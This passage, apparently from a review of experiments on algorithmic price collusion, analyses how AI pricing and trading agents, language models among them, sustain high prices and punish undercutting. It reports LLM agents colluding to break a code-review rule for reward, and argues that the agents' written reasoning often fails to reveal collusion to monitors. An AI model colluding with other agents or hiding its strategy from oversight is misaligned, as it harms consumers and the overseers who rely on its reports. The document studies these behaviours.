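Grim trigger did as badly as constant defection because it treated every departure from its own cooperative policy as defection. In Coins, a player can cooperate in many ways, such as by taking a different route to the same coin. The approximate tit-for-tat agent ignores differences that bring its partner no gain. Experiments that force deviations in such games face the same difficulty, because an unusual action may still be cooperative.

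Because a fixed defector is only one way to exploit an agent, Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze each agent and trained a selfish learner against it in Coins. The learner exploited the pure cooperator and grabbed coins from the defector, but it learned to cooperate with the approximate tit-for-tat agent, and both then scored more. The threat of punishment changed the learner's behaviour, but the researchers had designed the punishment rule themselves, and the agents learned only the two policies it switches between. The experiment is best read as a positive control showing that tests with fixed and learning partners can detect an agent that enforces cooperation.

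### A greedy newcomer among language models

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) disturbed a cooperating group by adding a member. In one of their three scenarios, language models fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit, and the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

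In the newcomer test, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o shared the resource for three months. A fifth then joined, with no information about those months and with instructions to maximise its own profit regardless of the others. The resource lasted all 12 months in 33.3 per cent of runs, compared with 53.3 per cent for five ordinary agents. The average total catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8, and catches became much less equal.

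With five runs in each of three scenarios, the survival rates amount to 5 of 15 runs against 8 of 15. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The fall in catches is more striking, but greed may not be the only cause. Four agents can sustainably take 12.5 tons each, so even a newcomer who took a modest catch would force them to cut back. A newcomer with neutral instructions would help separate the effect of greed from the effect of adding another agent.

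In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then took less after the others convinced it to. Piatti and colleagues describe this as the group getting the newcomer to follow its norm. It may have been persuasion rather than punishment, because the others need not have given up anything.

A newcomer that overfishes a shared stock also reduces its own future catches, even if nobody reacts. Suppose the newcomer takes 30 tons while the other four take 10 each. Only 30 tons remain, the stock recovers to 60, and the sustainable catch drops from 10 tons each to 6. To measure enforcement, an experimenter would need a further run in which the others keep to their old catches as far as the stock allows, like the unanswered deviation in Koulouris and Campajola's trading market.

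### Replacing one of two language models

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one member of a pair of agents after the two had begun to break a rule together. The agents are language models that check each other's work on computer code. The rule lets them accept work only on the basis of its complete log, but their messages are far too short to carry one. They can obey only by rejecting everything, while accepting usually earns a reward. Once both agents had accepted for the second time, Cahyono saved the pair's history and then wiped one agent's memory to make it a fresh agent.

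| Model | Remaining agent's acceptance rate, reward stopped | Collusion re-formed within five rounds, reward continuing | Same, with both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 73% | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56% | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

When the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, so the joint rule-breaking ended. The remaining agent often continued alone. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Joint rule-breaking also returned in 69 of 90 runs with a different model as the newcomer. Unlike the rematched Q-learners, these agents kept their behaviour when they met a new partner. The behaviour was stored in their memory, since wiping both agents' memories ended it in every case.

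Cahyono uses "collusion" for any round in which both agents accept, whether or not either would punish the other for refusing. One result could be a sign of such punishment. With the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna accepted 88 per cent of its old partner's work but only 73 per cent of the newcomer's, and Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 56 per cent. Cahyono attributes this to the newcomer drawing its partner back towards the rule, but a tit-for-tat player would also accept less often if the newcomer kept rejecting its work. A scripted newcomer that rejected work without mentioning the rule could help to distinguish the two explanations.

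## Language models as the agents under test

An experimenter can print out a Q-learner's whole strategy as a table, but can't do this for a language model. The model takes a prompt that describes the market and lists recent prices, then outputs its next price as text. Even with 15 possible prices, the 30 periods shown in Tran and Yu's prompts allow more than 10⁷⁰ different histories, so an experimenter can only sample the model's behaviour. The same prompt can also produce a different price each time, and small changes in wording can change prices substantially.

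Unlike Q-learners, language models write down their plans and reasons, which can be used as evidence. An agent that writes about avoiding a price war may be keeping its price high for that reason. But the text may have little to do with the prices the agent sets, and its rival might not respond to a price cut with a price war.

### Stated fear of price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard logit market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its cost, up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The prompt did not include the demand formula or any mention of collusion or retaliation.

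The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts, but clearly higher with the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that a lower price increases sales. The second prompt therefore gave the model no new information, and the difference in prices must come from what the wording emphasised.

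Fish and colleagues then searched the agents' plans for signs of a punishment strategy. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of these 221 came from agents given the first prompt.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound each session to a point between periods 2 and 13, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose its price again. The new prices were substantially higher. Inserting plans about undercutting in the same way lowered prices, so the effect depended on the content of the plans and not just on the loss of the old notes.

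The experiment shows that written plans influence GPT-4's prices. It is weaker evidence that fear of retaliation influences them, because each of the three implanted sentences also contained direct advice about pricing. One began "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price". An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it ignored the rest of the sentence. In implantation, the experimenter changes one agent's notes and observes the same agent's next price. Unlike a forced deviation, this does not test the rival's reaction to an undercut, on which enforcement depends.

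### The regression on the rival's last price

To look for evidence of actual punishment, Fish and colleagues used a regression on the recorded prices to estimate how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period. The coefficient on the rival's last price was positive, so an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. The effect faded over several periods and was stronger with the first prompt. They describe this as consistent with a reward–punishment scheme.

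It is also consistent with two firms that care only about current profit, since a best responder follows only part of its rival's price cut, so successive reactions shrink. Tran and Yu cite coefficients for GPT-4 of 0.103 with the first prompt and 0.022 with the second, well below the 0.43 that a best responder would produce near the Nash price.

Tran and Yu ran the same protocol with a placebo. They told gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, to maximise profit in the current period only. An agent with this goal has no reason to punish anybody, yet its coefficient was 0.21, twice GPT-4's. The forced deviations gave a different picture from the regression:

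| Agent | Regression coefficient | Response to a forced 10% cut | A best responder's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, current period only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 |

GPT-5.2's regression coefficient is almost the same as the placebo's, but its response to the forced cut, per unit of the cut, was about five times as strong. The regression also fails completely when both agents charge a constant price, as in a successful cartel, because there is no variation to analyse.

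GPT-4 may still have punished undercutting. Tran and Yu did not test it, and neither study shows how it responds to a forced undercut.

### Forced cuts against prompted models

Tran and Yu audited nine models that were prompted but not trained for the market. Six open-weight models were given Tran and Yu's own prompt, and the two gpt-oss models and GPT-5.2 were given Fish and colleagues' prompt. Only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. Of the others, Qwen3-32B came closest. Its response to a best-response cut was 0.51 per unit, slightly more than a best responder's. But a version told to ignore the future still responded by 0.48, so deterrence did not explain the response.

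GPT-5.2 matched a forced 10 per cent cut almost exactly, with an average response of 1.01 ± 0.11 over 24 cuts. Those cuts came from only eight sessions. Counting each session as one observation reduces the lower limit of the interval to 0.77, which is still about twice a best responder's response of 0.37. A placebo version whose objective covered only the current period had a response of 0.45 for one period and almost none after that.

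The eight sessions themselves varied a great deal. The table gives average prices and profits over the second half of each:

| Outcome | Price index | Profit relative to Nash profit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, near the monopoly price | 0.75 and 0.88 | 1.47 and 1.50 |
| Steady, far above the monopoly price | 2.41 | 0.61 |
| Low | 0.19 and 0.23 | 1.15 and 1.18 |
| One firm much dearer than the other | 1.68 | 1.29 |
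| Still falling at the end | 1.41 and 2.32 | 1.18 and 0.71 |

Average profit was only 1.14 times the Nash profit, and not significantly above it, even though the average price index of 1.23 would suggest more than complete collusion. This is because prices in several sessions were so high that they reduced the firms' profits. Fish and colleagues report that their findings still hold with GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions lasted 100 periods instead of 300, so some may have been too short for prices to settle.

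Across all eight sessions, the forced price cut changed the deviator's profit by −0.49 ± 0.62 of a period's Nash profit, an estimate too imprecise to show that undercutting loses money. Tran and Yu therefore returned to the two sessions with near-monopoly prices and forced six more cuts in each. GPT-5.2 again matched the cuts in full, and the deviator lost 0.28 of a period's Nash profit in one session and 0.41 in the other.

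Even these losses are not clear evidence of punishment. The researchers reran one of the two sessions with the same prices and written plans, but replaced the sentence about the agent's goal with one that told it to consider only the current period. The rival's response fell to 0.40, about what a best responder would do, but the price cut still lost 0.29. They calculated that a cut at that price should break even against a best responder. The extra loss came from changes in the deviator's own later prices. Only the size of the rival's response distinguished the two versions, so the conclusion that GPT-5.2 punishes depends on that difference.

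This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 matches price cuts because the future matters to its goal. It is much weaker evidence about how often GPT-5.2 sustains a cartel, because the researchers picked the two sessions where it did so for retesting after seeing their prices.

The tested version of GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. Tran and Yu also tested the newer GPT-5.5, but only in their trading market and with little reasoning. It traded at almost exactly the competitive level, so it had no collusive outcome to enforce, and its response to a deviation was indistinguishable from zero. They did not test other companies' frontier models or agents that can use tools.

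### Changing the currency

Some language models charge high prices because they tend to choose particular numbers. Tran and Yu detect this by multiplying the currency unit by ten. A product that cost 1 to make now costs 10, the Nash price rises from 1.473 to 14.73, and the monopoly price rises from 1.925 to 19.25. Customers buy the same quantities at the rescaled prices, so all profits rise tenfold. Because the firms' incentives are unchanged, the price index of any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, stays the same. If an agent's index changes, the agent is following some rule about numbers.

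Simple rules show what the test can and cannot detect:

| Rule | Price when cost is 1 | Price index | Price when cost is 10 | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.50 to cost | 1.50 | 0.06 | 10.50 | −0.94 |
| Always charge 1.81 more than nothing, whatever the unit | 1.81 | 0.75 | 1.81 | −2.86 |
| Charge twice the cost | 2.00 | 1.17 | 20.00 | 1.17 |

The first rule looks competitive in one currency and far too cheap in the other. The third rule passes the test, even though it is also fixed and does not respond to the rival. A stable index therefore does not prove that an agent is behaving strategically, although an unstable one is strong evidence that it isn't.

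Most of the prompted models failed this test. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had a price index of 0.85 in the original currency, which would normally count as strong collusion. With prices ten times as high, its index was −0.09, slightly below the competitive level. Mistral-7B's index fell from 0.75 to 0.09 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.96 to 0.25. Of the six open-weight models tested with Tran and Yu's prompt, only Qwen3-4B had an index that stayed the same within the margin of error. Its index was about twice the monopoly level, and at that level it earned less than the Nash profit in the original currency. GPT-5.2 was not tested this way, so its near-monopoly prices could still depend partly on the currency.

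Fish and colleagues had anticipated that units might matter, so they ran their GPT-4 sessions in three currencies, with seven runs for each combination of currency and prompt, and converted the results to a common scale. Using several currencies prevents one unit from determining the average, but averaging can also hide differences between currencies.

In the trading market, Tran and Yu vary the volume of random orders instead. When random orders are four times as large, an informed trader should order four times as much, but models without reasoning barely changed their orders. Two Qwen3-8B traders ordered 0.80 per unit of the asset's value in the smaller market, where the competitive level is 0.35, and 0.93 in the larger market, where it is 1.41. Nearly the same behaviour therefore looked very aggressive in the smaller market and more restrained than a cartel's in the larger one.

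A model can also scale its orders correctly and still follow a rule. GPT-5.4-nano ordered 1.88 when it was alone in the larger market, close to the optimum of 2. With one rival it ordered 0.92, slightly less than a cartel member would. With two rivals it still ordered 0.91, although both the competitive and the cartel levels fall when another trader joins. It seems to have halved its order whenever the prompt mentioned competition, which happens to roughly match a cartel member's order when there is exactly one rival.

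### Writing about retaliation and retaliating

Price wars or retaliation came up in 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's responses, and the model matched price cuts. They came up in about 15 per cent of responses from Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but that model followed forced cuts no more than a best responder would. Tran and Yu found the same gap between text and pricing in the other open-weight models whose responses mentioned retaliation.

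Even an explicit rule does not determine what an agent will do. By the end of the sessions, 9 of 16 GPT-5.2 agents had written a plan to match a lower price from their competitor. When the researchers rebuilt a session with a goal that ignored the future, the agent's prompt still contained the same plan, but the agent no longer fully matched its competitor's price cut.

Traders' messages could be misleading in another way. Tran and Yu let pairs of traders exchange one short message per period. Between 79 and 84 per cent of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together, as members of a cartel might, but more than half proposed trading *more*, for example by both buying when the asset was valuable, whereas a cartel would trade less. These pairs traded far more aggressively than competitors would. None of the messages the researchers examined threatened a trader who broke an agreement, and no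 deviation drew a significant response.

Conversely, an agent can punish without writing about it. The trained agents described below keep no notes and write only a price, yet some match every price cut. A regulator who relied on written reasoning would find no evidence of this punishment. Lee and Park's *Faithful yet collusive* (2026), which Tran and Yu cite, likewise argues that monitoring pricing agents' reasoning cannot detect their collusion.

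### What training taught small models

A model that has only been prompted relies on habits from its general training. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to see which habits are profitable in a market. They trained small models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Before this training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than the monopoly price, earned 13 per cent of the Nash profit and ignored its rival.

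The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares eight attempts by the model at the same 16-period market, with the same random draws. It credits each price with the profit from its own period and from later periods, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. Training then makes prices with above-average credit more likely and the others less likely. It cannot credit a price the model never tries, and it has no difference to learn from if all eight attempts use the same price.

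After training against one kind of partner, each model played against a copy of itself:

| Training partner | Usual price | Response to a forced 10% cut | Deviator's gain, in periods of Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Habitual cheater (first run) | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned within 50 rounds of training to price at 0.50 above its cost, very close to the Nash price. It kept the same 0.50 when costs and prices were ten times as high. A copy never undercuts it systematically, so self-play doesn't reward the model for making its price depend on its rival's. The price cut loses money only because a firm already near its best price gains nothing by cutting further.

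A model trained against a tit-for-tat partner learns to keep its price high because undercutting is unprofitable. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model never has to respond to an undercut during training. When a copy of itself undercuts, it does nothing to punish the cut. This happened in all three training runs.

The cheater is a scripted rival that normally charges the monopoly price. From the third period on, it cuts that price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. The model can stop the cheating only through a costly price war. It has to respond to a cut by pricing at least 0.1 below both the cheater's last price and the Nash price, after which the cheater charges the monopoly price for ten periods.

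The model learned instead to match the cheater's last price because it earns more immediately by doing so, even though the cheater doesn't change its behavior in response. Suppose the cheater charges 1.60 and the model copies that price in the next period. If the cheater has gone back to 1.925, the model undercuts it and earns 0.407 instead of 0.338. If the cheater charges 1.60 again, the model earns 0.272 instead of 0.171.

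When two copies of such a model meet, the same habit can act as punishment. In four of nine training runs, it enforced a high price. In three others, after one copy cut its price by 10 per cent, the two alternated as the cheaper firm each period for a while, and the cut was profitable. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. All nine had behaved similarly in training, but none had been exposed to a copy's responses there.

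Some of these verdicts depend on how many periods the experimenter measures. If both firms charge 2.00, a firm that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains 0.39 of a period's Nash profit while it is the cheaper firm, and loses 0.43 when it is undercut in return. If the firms only echo each other's cuts, the low price alternates between them for ever, and the deviator loses 0.18 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. Over the nine periods that Tran and Yu measured, it gains 0.20, because it is the cheaper firm in five of them and the more expensive one in four. Over ten periods it would lose 0.07.

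### Why small cuts still pay

The copies' usual price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, and this makes their enforcement weak. A small cut brings both firms closer to the most profitable price, even if the rival matches it. The table shows changes in the deviator's profit per period, as a percentage of the Nash profit:

| Cut from 2.00 | Only the deviator is cheaper | Only the rival is cheaper | Both keep the lower price |
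|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| 5% | +23 | −21 | +2 |
| 10% | +39 | −43 | −3 |
| 20% | +42 | −85 | −27 |

After a 5 per cent cut, the deviator gains more from undercutting than it loses when its rival undercuts in turn. Both firms also earn slightly more than before if they stay at 1.90, so matching the cut does not deter it. With a 20 per cent cut, the deviator gains hardly more at first than with a 10 per cent cut, but it loses far more once the rival matches. The measured results from the first training run fit this pattern, with cuts of 2 and 5 per cent gaining the deviator 0.07 and 0.11 times one period's Nash profit at the training discount factor, and cuts of 10 and 20 per cent losing it 0.06 and 1.22 times that profit.

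Either firm could therefore profit by cutting its price slightly, so the pair is not in equilibrium. It is still harder to undercut profitably than a pair trained against tit-for-tat, where price cuts of every tested size were profitable.

The matching rule also depends partly on the scale of prices. When prices were ten times as high, the prices set by copies from two of the four enforcing runs fell well below the competitive level. When Tran and Yu continued training the first run's model in self-play, it kept matching cuts at first, but the response faded sooner and a 10 per cent cut became profitable. Once the copies stopped cheating in training, the model was no longer rewarded for maintaining its response.

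### Price wars that the models did not try

Against the cheater, a model that charged the monopoly price and answered each cheat with a price war would have earned about 5 per cent more over a session than one that matched the cheater's price, even though a war costs 27 per cent of a period's Nash profit while it lasts. None of the language models found this strategy on its own.

The models failed because they hardly ever started a war, not because the rewards were delayed. Tran and Yu calculate that a war early in a session would have received more credit than a match, by a full period's Nash profit. In each of the nine runs, the model started between 5 and 23 wars in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. Larger untrained models did not start wars more often. Four Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters started two in 31,543 answers.

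One likely reason is that the prompt contains the price needed for a match but not the price needed for a price war. The models readily copy numbers in the prompt. With the line "Reference price: 1.34." added, untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly that price in 51 per cent of sessions, although its median price without the line was 8.60. Most of the trained models also opened at 1.34, but they did so when there was nobody to punish, so showing them the number did not teach them a strategy.

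Q-learners, which try every price at random, did discover the price war. In 49 of 50 runs they used it regularly against the cheater, after about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With a similar amount of experience, they did so in only one run of 50. The difference therefore comes from how widely and how long an agent explores, not from any special ability of Q-learners to reason about punishment.

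Tran and Yu then added the missing experience to training by replacing one in ten of the model's answers to cheating with a price war and crediting the result as if the model had chosen it. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars in 30 to 58 per cent of its own answers. In the first run, the cheater cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash profit.

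In further runs, the model did not learn the price wars when they took place but the researchers left them out of the update. When the researchers forced the same low price at times when no one had cheated, the model learned to charge it unprovoked and rarely charged it in response to cheating. When they replaced the war with random prices, the model still learned the price war in two of three runs, though more slowly.

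Learning to wage a price war did not make the models punish deviations reliably. When copies of the four models played each other, they settled near 2.00, a price that the cheater never charges. In three of the four runs, they matched a 10 per cent price cut for one period, and the cut was profitable. The first run's model could still wage a price war. When the experimenter held both firms at the monopoly price and then cut one firm's price by 20 per cent, the deviator lost almost four periods' Nash profit. The same percentage cut from 2.00 cost it only 0.74 periods' Nash profit.

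In another run, whether a price cut started a war depended on the period in which it was made. The prompt shows the period number, and training sessions lasted 16 periods. A 20 per cent cut in period 3 started a war from either price, but when both firms had been charging 2.00, the other firm merely followed the same cut in period 51. An experimenter could therefore find harsh punishment or mild matching in the same model, depending on the period and the starting price. Only one of the four runs produced copies that punished every tested cut from the price at which they settled.

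Results from other small models were similarly uneven. Llama-3.2-1B learned the forced war in two runs, but its copies drifted down to about the Nash price or lower. Qwen3-4B learned it in three runs, and one pair of copies enforced a high price. Qwen3-0.6B, trained with a different algorithm (PPO) and no forced wars, again learned matching, and its copies enforced a high price in all three runs, though only narrowly in one.

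These training results come from one preprint, which used models of at most 4 billion parameters and between one and nine runs per design. They show that training can produce agents that enforce high prices without any reward for deterring rivals. They do not reliably show how often this happens, and larger models, or models trained for longer, could find strategies that these models missed.

### Markets with different models

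Companies in a real market may use different models, goals and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several such combinations, mainly with agents based on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in its prompt.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
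| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three, four and five patient agents | 36%, 11% and 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience, data and algorithm weaken collusion, while a difference in model size does not. In the mixed-size pair, the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues, however, report that prices stayed high in their experiments even when firms used different pricing agents, so the effect of such differences probably depends on which agents are competing.

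These prices do not by themselves show enforcement. Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by high and stable prices, and say that their experiments do not identify the mechanism. They argue that the price harms consumers, whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but their explanation for the fall in prices relies on punishment. They say that a short-sighted agent cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so its partner has less reason to cooperate.

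The mixed pair's 10 per cent is close to the average of the 22 and 0 per cent in the two matched pairs. It could therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that a patient prompt leads to a high price, a short-sighted prompt leads to a low one, and neither agent responds to the other.

The rise with three agents is also hard to interpret, because the percentages have different upper limits. In the standard logit market, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the Nash price with two firms and 46 per cent above it with three. If Keppo and colleagues' market is similar, their results of 22 and 36 per cent correspond to price indices of about 0.72 and 0.78, which are much closer together.

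Forced deviations can separate these explanations by testing each agent in turn. Tran and Yu did this with their own mixed pair, one model trained against tit-for-tat and the other against the cheater. Both charged 2.00. When the tit-for-tat-trained model cut its price by 10 per cent, its partner matched the cut, which lost 0.49 periods' worth of Nash profit. When the cheater-trained model made the same cut, its partner did not respond, and the cut gained 0.40 periods' worth.
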